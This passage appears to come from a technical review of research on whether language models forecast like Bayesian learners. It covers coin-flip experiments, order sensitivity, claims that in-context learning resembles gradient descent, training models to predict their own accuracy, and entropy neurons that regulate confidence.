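Stating the bias in the prompt, as in "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time", hardly helped models without instruction tuning. They still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever X was. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when X was 0 or 100. Showing example flips worked better than stating the bias. Three flips improved the predictions considerably, although even 100 did not make them fully accurate. Size made little difference within the Pythia family, and the largest model was often worse at using the flips.

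To study the updates, they generated 100 flips from a coin that landed heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and 25% for the last 50. Ordinary Bayesian updating did not fit the models' predictions well, so they added a discount factor γ. The rule keeps one running total for heads and one for tails. At each flip it multiplies both totals by γ, then adds 1 to the total for the side that came up. The predicted probability of heads is the heads total divided by the sum of the two totals. With γ = 1 the totals are ordinary counts, and with a smaller γ older flips count for less.

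The values Gupta and colleagues fitted suggest that they are wrong to call the discount slight and to attribute most errors to poor priors rather than faulty updates. After many flips, the latest one has a weight of 1 − γ in the forecast, and the discounted counts add up to 1/(1 − γ), the effective number of flips the model uses.

| Model | Fitted γ | Effective memory (flips) | Weight of the latest flip |
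|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 | 53% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 | 9% |

An ideal learner that assumed the coin never changed would give the fiftieth flip a weight of about 2%. Some forgetting is sensible because the coin did change, but it changed only once in 100 flips, and a memory of two flips would suit a coin that changes constantly. A poor prior matters less as flips accumulate, so it can't be why the models were still inaccurate after 100 flips.

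Discounting also shows that forecasts can be a martingale even when the order of the flips matters a great deal. Suppose γ is 0.5, and the totals are 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails, so the forecast is 75% heads. Heads would raise it to 87.5% and tails would lower it to 37.5%, and the average of the two, weighted by their forecast probabilities, is again 75%. If such a model extended the sequence with its own samples, it would eventually produce only heads or only tails, as if every coin had two heads or two tails. The spread between its generated sequences would not shrink as it observed more real flips. That resembles the slow shrinkage Falck and colleagues found in two of their models, though nobody has shown that forgetting was the cause.

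In an earlier experiment, described in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024) gave versions of GPT-3.5 sequences that repeated a pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. The model continued short prompts with seemingly random flips, but switched abruptly to repeating the pattern when the prompt was longer. When they asked whether a random process had produced the sequence, the answer also changed abruptly from "random" to "non-random".

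They interpret these switches as evidence that the model selects the most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them, because they expect averaging to produce gradual change. But averaging can also produce abrupt changes. If one hypothesis is a fair coin and the other is an exact pattern, each flip that fits the pattern doubles the odds in its favour. The pattern's probability then rises from 10% to 90% in about six flips, however improbable it was at the start, so only a faster switch would be evidence against averaging.

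### What does sensitivity to order cost?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail the martingale tests, but argue for measuring how much the failures increase log loss. Suppose the right probability of heads is 50%, and a model says 60% when the examples come in one order and 40% in another. Each forecast has an expected log loss 0.029 bits above the minimum. The two forecasts average to 50%, so all of the extra loss comes from sensitivity to order. Chlon and colleagues prove that the extra loss is always the sum of the loss due to error in the order-averaged forecast and the loss added by using a single order instead of the average.

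After 256 flips, Qwen2.5 7B lost 0.020 bits per flip more than a Bayesian predictor, and the 14B model lost 0.011 more. These gaps are large compared with the Bayesian predictor's own extra loss from not knowing the coin's bias, which is about 0.72/n bits after n flips, or 0.003 bits here. The 7B model therefore predicted about as well as a Bayesian predictor that had seen only 30 flips, and the 14B model about as well as one that had seen 50.

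In a companion test, averaging over many orders of the flips reduced the extra loss to 0.002 and 0.001 bits. We would expect this if the main fault is forgetting. A model that relies too heavily on recent flips makes errors that depend on which flips come last, and averaging over orders largely cancels those errors.

Even close agreement with the Bayesian answer after 256 flips would be weak evidence, because by then the raw share of heads gives almost the same forecast. Chlon and colleagues also tested short prompts, where the raw share is a poor forecast because it gives tails a probability of zero after two heads. Qwen's order-averaged forecasts were much closer to the Bayesian ones, because it gave some probability to outcomes that had not yet appeared.

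In the test closest to the regression experiments, Chlon and colleagues had Qwen continue lists of x and y values. They compared its predictions with the full Bayesian answer, whose error bars widen where the slope is uncertain, and with a least-squares line whose error bars reflected only the noise. With four examples, the 7B model was closer to the Bayesian answer in 95% of prompts, and its variance had a correlation of 0.57 with the correct variance. Its predictions still differed from the Bayesian answer by 0.77 bits. A pretrained model's error bars thus respond to uncertainty about the line, but they are far less accurate than those of a small network trained on regression.

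Two further experiments tested how the models make their forecasts. In the first, the researchers could read the numbers of heads and flips so far almost perfectly from the activations of Qwen and Llama. In the second, they transplanted the relevant part of Qwen's activations from one prompt to another, and the forecast for the second prompt moved about 88% of the way to the forecast for the first. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The transplant shows that Qwen uses the counts, which the readout alone could not show.

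They traced the effect of order to positional encoding. In small transformers trained from scratch on coin flips, removing the encoding made the forecasts independent of the order of the flips. With the encoding, the variance of the forecasts between orders was at most about 0.000001, compared with about 0.005 in Qwen on a similar prediction task. The small transformers had learned from their training data that the order of flips is irrelevant, which training on ordinary text does little to teach.

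Order can matter more in practical use. When models answered factual questions from pieces of evidence in arbitrary order, averaging over orders lowered the loss by 0.15 bits per token for Qwen but only 0.014 for Llama 3.1 8B. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, averaging over 16 orders of the examples lowered the loss by only about 0.003 bits. "Bayesian" therefore describes the models better in some uses than in others. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that Bayesian models remain useful for systems that follow them only roughly, because the deviations are informative.

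### Tests from 2026

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) repeated the coin experiment as a conversation in which the model receives one flip per turn. After 75 heads in 100 flips, for example, the correct forecast is 74.5% heads. The study tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion weights. Larger models were better at distinguishing between coins with 25%, 50% and 75% heads. But small models' forecasts often stayed too close to 50%, and large models' forecasts often went too far toward 0% or 100%.

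The overshooting may come from how the model interprets the prompt, which asks it to predict the next flip and offers heads and tails as options. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should answer "heads" every time, even if the coin lands heads only 75% of the time. A model that interprets the question this way will give heads a probability near 1 even if it has estimated the coin's bias correctly. This ambiguity doesn't arise for small networks trained on flips, because expected log loss is lowest when they predict the true probability.

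Another test in the same study gave models film ratings from a user of one of four types. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of how the user would rate another film. A small network trained on a hidden Markov model is rewarded for inferring the hidden state only through better predictions. But a language model can apparently answer a question about a hidden quantity without using the answer in its other predictions.

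*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) proposes prompts that separate a model's estimate of a coin's probability of heads from its confidence in that estimate. Some prompts instruct the model to assume a probability, some state that the probability is known exactly, and some instruct the model to use it whatever the flips show. The model then predicts the next flip or the number of heads in the next 100. This removes an ambiguity in Gupta and colleagues' statement about the coin, which didn't specify whether later flips could overrule it.

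Most of these coin tests use older open models and read the answer from a single next-token prediction. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests newer models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, with and without written reasoning before the answer. In one task, a model uses experimental results to identify which of eight invented classes a protein belongs to. In a harder version, Gemini 2.5 Pro can also run Python code. A model that runs code can calculate 6/34 exactly, however poor its next-token probabilities are, so the coin results don't set a limit on what current systems can do.

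### Do language models learn by gradient descent?

The best-documented case of generalizing too far from regression tasks concerns how in-context learning works. Several papers in 2022 and 2023 argued that a transformer reading a prompt does something equivalent to gradient descent, without changing its actual weights. Gradient descent trains neural networks by repeatedly changing their weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

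The mathematical basis is simple. Start a linear model with weights of zero and take one step of size η to reduce half the sum of squared errors on the examples. The new weights are η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new input x is

η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x).

This is a sum of earlier outputs, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new input, which is what a simplified attention layer computes. For the single example (1, 1) and a step size of 0.5, the prediction at x = 3 is 1.5, the same as the prediction after one round of corrections in Kang and colleagues' construction.

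Akyürek and colleagues showed in 2022 that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out steps of gradient descent. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues gave a simpler construction and claimed that transformers trained on regression actually learn in context by gradient descent. Dai and colleagues extended the claim to GPT models the same year, describing in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

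Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that these are different claims. That some weights can make a transformer perform gradient descent on a given task does not imply that training on ordinary text produces such weights. They raise several objections to the constructions:

- More than 99.99% of the entries in two of von Oswald and colleagues' weight matrices would have to be zero at the size of LLaMA 7B. The real matrices are far less sparse.
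- The construction divides by the number of examples, so its weights would have to change with the length of the prompt. (Kang and colleagues' results suggest that standard attention can avoid this problem.)
- A model keeps its ability to learn from examples during training while its weights continue to change, so the ability cannot depend on one exact setting.

They then compared the two kinds of learning in LLaMA 7B on four text classification datasets. The model either received up to eight examples in its prompt or trained on the same examples by gradient descent. The training updated either all the weights or only one matrix in a middle or deep layer, where the earlier papers suggested the process might happen. Learning from the prompt usually gave higher accuracy than gradient descent. The ten most probable next tokens also overlapped less between the two methods than between two prompts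 with the same examples in different orders.

LLaMA's answers also depended on the order of the examples, whereas gradient descent on all the examples at once gives the same result in any order. Variants of gradient descent that process examples one at a time do depend on order, but less than LLaMA did.

These experiments refute a strict equivalence, but they do not rule out every version of the idea. The fine-tuning ran for 200 passes over a handful of examples, while the constructions perform only a few steps, so the comparison was not well matched. Models fine-tuned with different settings also shared few of their top tokens with each other, so a low overlap with in-context learning is weaker evidence against equivalence. Shen and colleagues call the question open, conceding that a universal equivalence may be too strong a hypothesis and that they could not search every part of the model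 for a hidden learner.

A follow-up, *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023), found that even untrained language models, which can't learn from examples, scored about as well as trained ones on the measures of similarity to gradient descent. A variant of gradient descent in which each layer depends only on the layers below it matched in-context learning better than the standard version did.

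Several features of the toy setup had made the claim plausible. Every training sequence was a list of input-output pairs from a linear function, so researchers trained the network on exactly the ability they then tested. (This is also true of TabPFN, so its success on tables is no evidence about models trained on text.) The simplified attention layer and the squared error made the correspondence exact. And in linear regression, gradient descent, least squares and Bayesian inference soon give nearly the same predictions, so a close match to one of them doesn't show which method the network uses.

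*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a task that resembles language more closely but still has a known answer. For each training sequence, a program draws a random regular language, defined by a small machine that moves between states and emits a symbol at each move. The prompt contains several strings from this language, and the network has to predict the next symbols. The data are discrete symbols whose order matters, and the latent task is a set of rules instead of a slope.

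Transformers did better on the toy task than recurrent networks. They seemed to rely on attention heads that look for earlier occurrences of the last few symbols and check what followed. The researchers then built such heads into models with 340 million weights and trained them on ordinary text, which lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by up to 6.7%. The networks in the toy task were trained specifically to learn from prompts, so the task does not explain why that ability arises from ordinary text. But the finding led to a testable prediction about text models, whereas the similarity between models' outputs and those of gradient descent did not.

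### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

The tests so far concern uncertainty about the task in the prompt. Meta-level uncertainty about stored facts is harder to test, and the copying test that worked in a toy task gave much weaker results on LLaMA. A more direct approach is to train a model to predict whether it will answer correctly.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, did this with ten open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The model sees the question and options and estimates its accuracy before answering. Accuracy here means the probability it gives to the right option. Training adjusted a small set of added weights and a linear probe, and the test questions came from topics held out of training. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their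 accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73. (The untrained models had to state a number in words, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

The improvement combined two signals, one that follows accuracy and one that follows consistency. Consistency is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads it evenly across the options. Accuracy and consistency differ when a model is confidently wrong. For example, if it gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

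| Qwen3.5 9B, tested on | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions from new topics | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic of a new type | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the model's estimates were far too high when it reliably chose a wrong answer. The arithmetic questions were much closer to those in training. When a model trained on arithmetic judged science or medical questions, its estimates also followed consistency. The farther a question was from the nearest training questions, the more the estimates followed consistency rather than accuracy. The estimates also came to follow consistency earlier in training than accuracy. A probe halfway through the network still followed consistency but largely failed to follow accuracy.

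Relying on consistency makes sense when a model has no other information. Suppose that on unfamiliar questions, an option to which the model gives 97% is right 70% of the time. Its average accuracy on such questions is then 0.68. This is the best single estimate for all of them, including the 30% where that option is wrong, because the model cannot identify its firmly held false beliefs from consistency alone. If it spreads its probability evenly over four options, its accuracy is always 0.25. The best estimate therefore never falls below chance, and neither did the model's estimates on the medical questions.

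To follow its own accuracy, a model needs to know how well it does on particular kinds of question, for instance that it is bad at multiplying large numbers. Yax and colleagues compare this knowledge to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model answer. Such knowledge could lower the model's rate of guessing on a familiar benchmark without lowering it on new subjects.

No small task predicted that training would produce these two signals, or the order in which they appeared. The flag task did point to part of the problem, which is that a network can appear to know what it has learned when it only recognizes the type of question. Johnson and colleagues' pair training has a similar blind spot for widespread misconceptions. For a cleaner test, a researcher could use invented biographies, plant false facts about some people, train the model to predict its accuracy on others, and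 measure how far from the training examples it could still recognize its false beliefs.

The evidence is limited because the models answered without written reasoning and most were small. Arithmetic also differs from medicine in ways other than its distance from the training questions. Finally, the added weights made the model unable to answer questions, so the experiment shows what a separate monitor can learn from a model, not how the model would behave if it had this information while answering.

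### Neurons that adjust confidence

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) looked for parts of a language model that regulate its confidence. It studied models with up to 7 billion weights and found "entropy neurons" in the last layer. These neurons have large output weights but barely favour any token over another, because they write mostly in directions that have little effect on the final step, which turns activations into token scores.

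Entropy neurons act through normalization. Before the final step, the model rescales its activations to a standard size. If an entropy neuron adds a large component in a direction that the final step ignores, the rescaling shrinks everything else, and the scores move closer together. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. Halving the scores gives 67%, 24% and 9%. The ranking stays the same, but the entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.20 bits. Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that move the prediction toward or away from overall word frequencies in text.

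Work on small tasks had not predicted these neurons. The log-loss argument determines what a network should output but not which parts should set its confidence. Ravfogel and colleagues later found a similar use of normalization in a small transformer, but in that case they knew that a false statement had lowered the network's confidence. An entropy neuron in a language model changes the total uncertainty, and its activity alone doesn't show whether the model lacks a fact or the text could reasonably continue in many ways. Researchers could look for such neurons in a network trained on the flag task and test whether the same neurons respond both to fixed answers the network doesn't know and to random answers.
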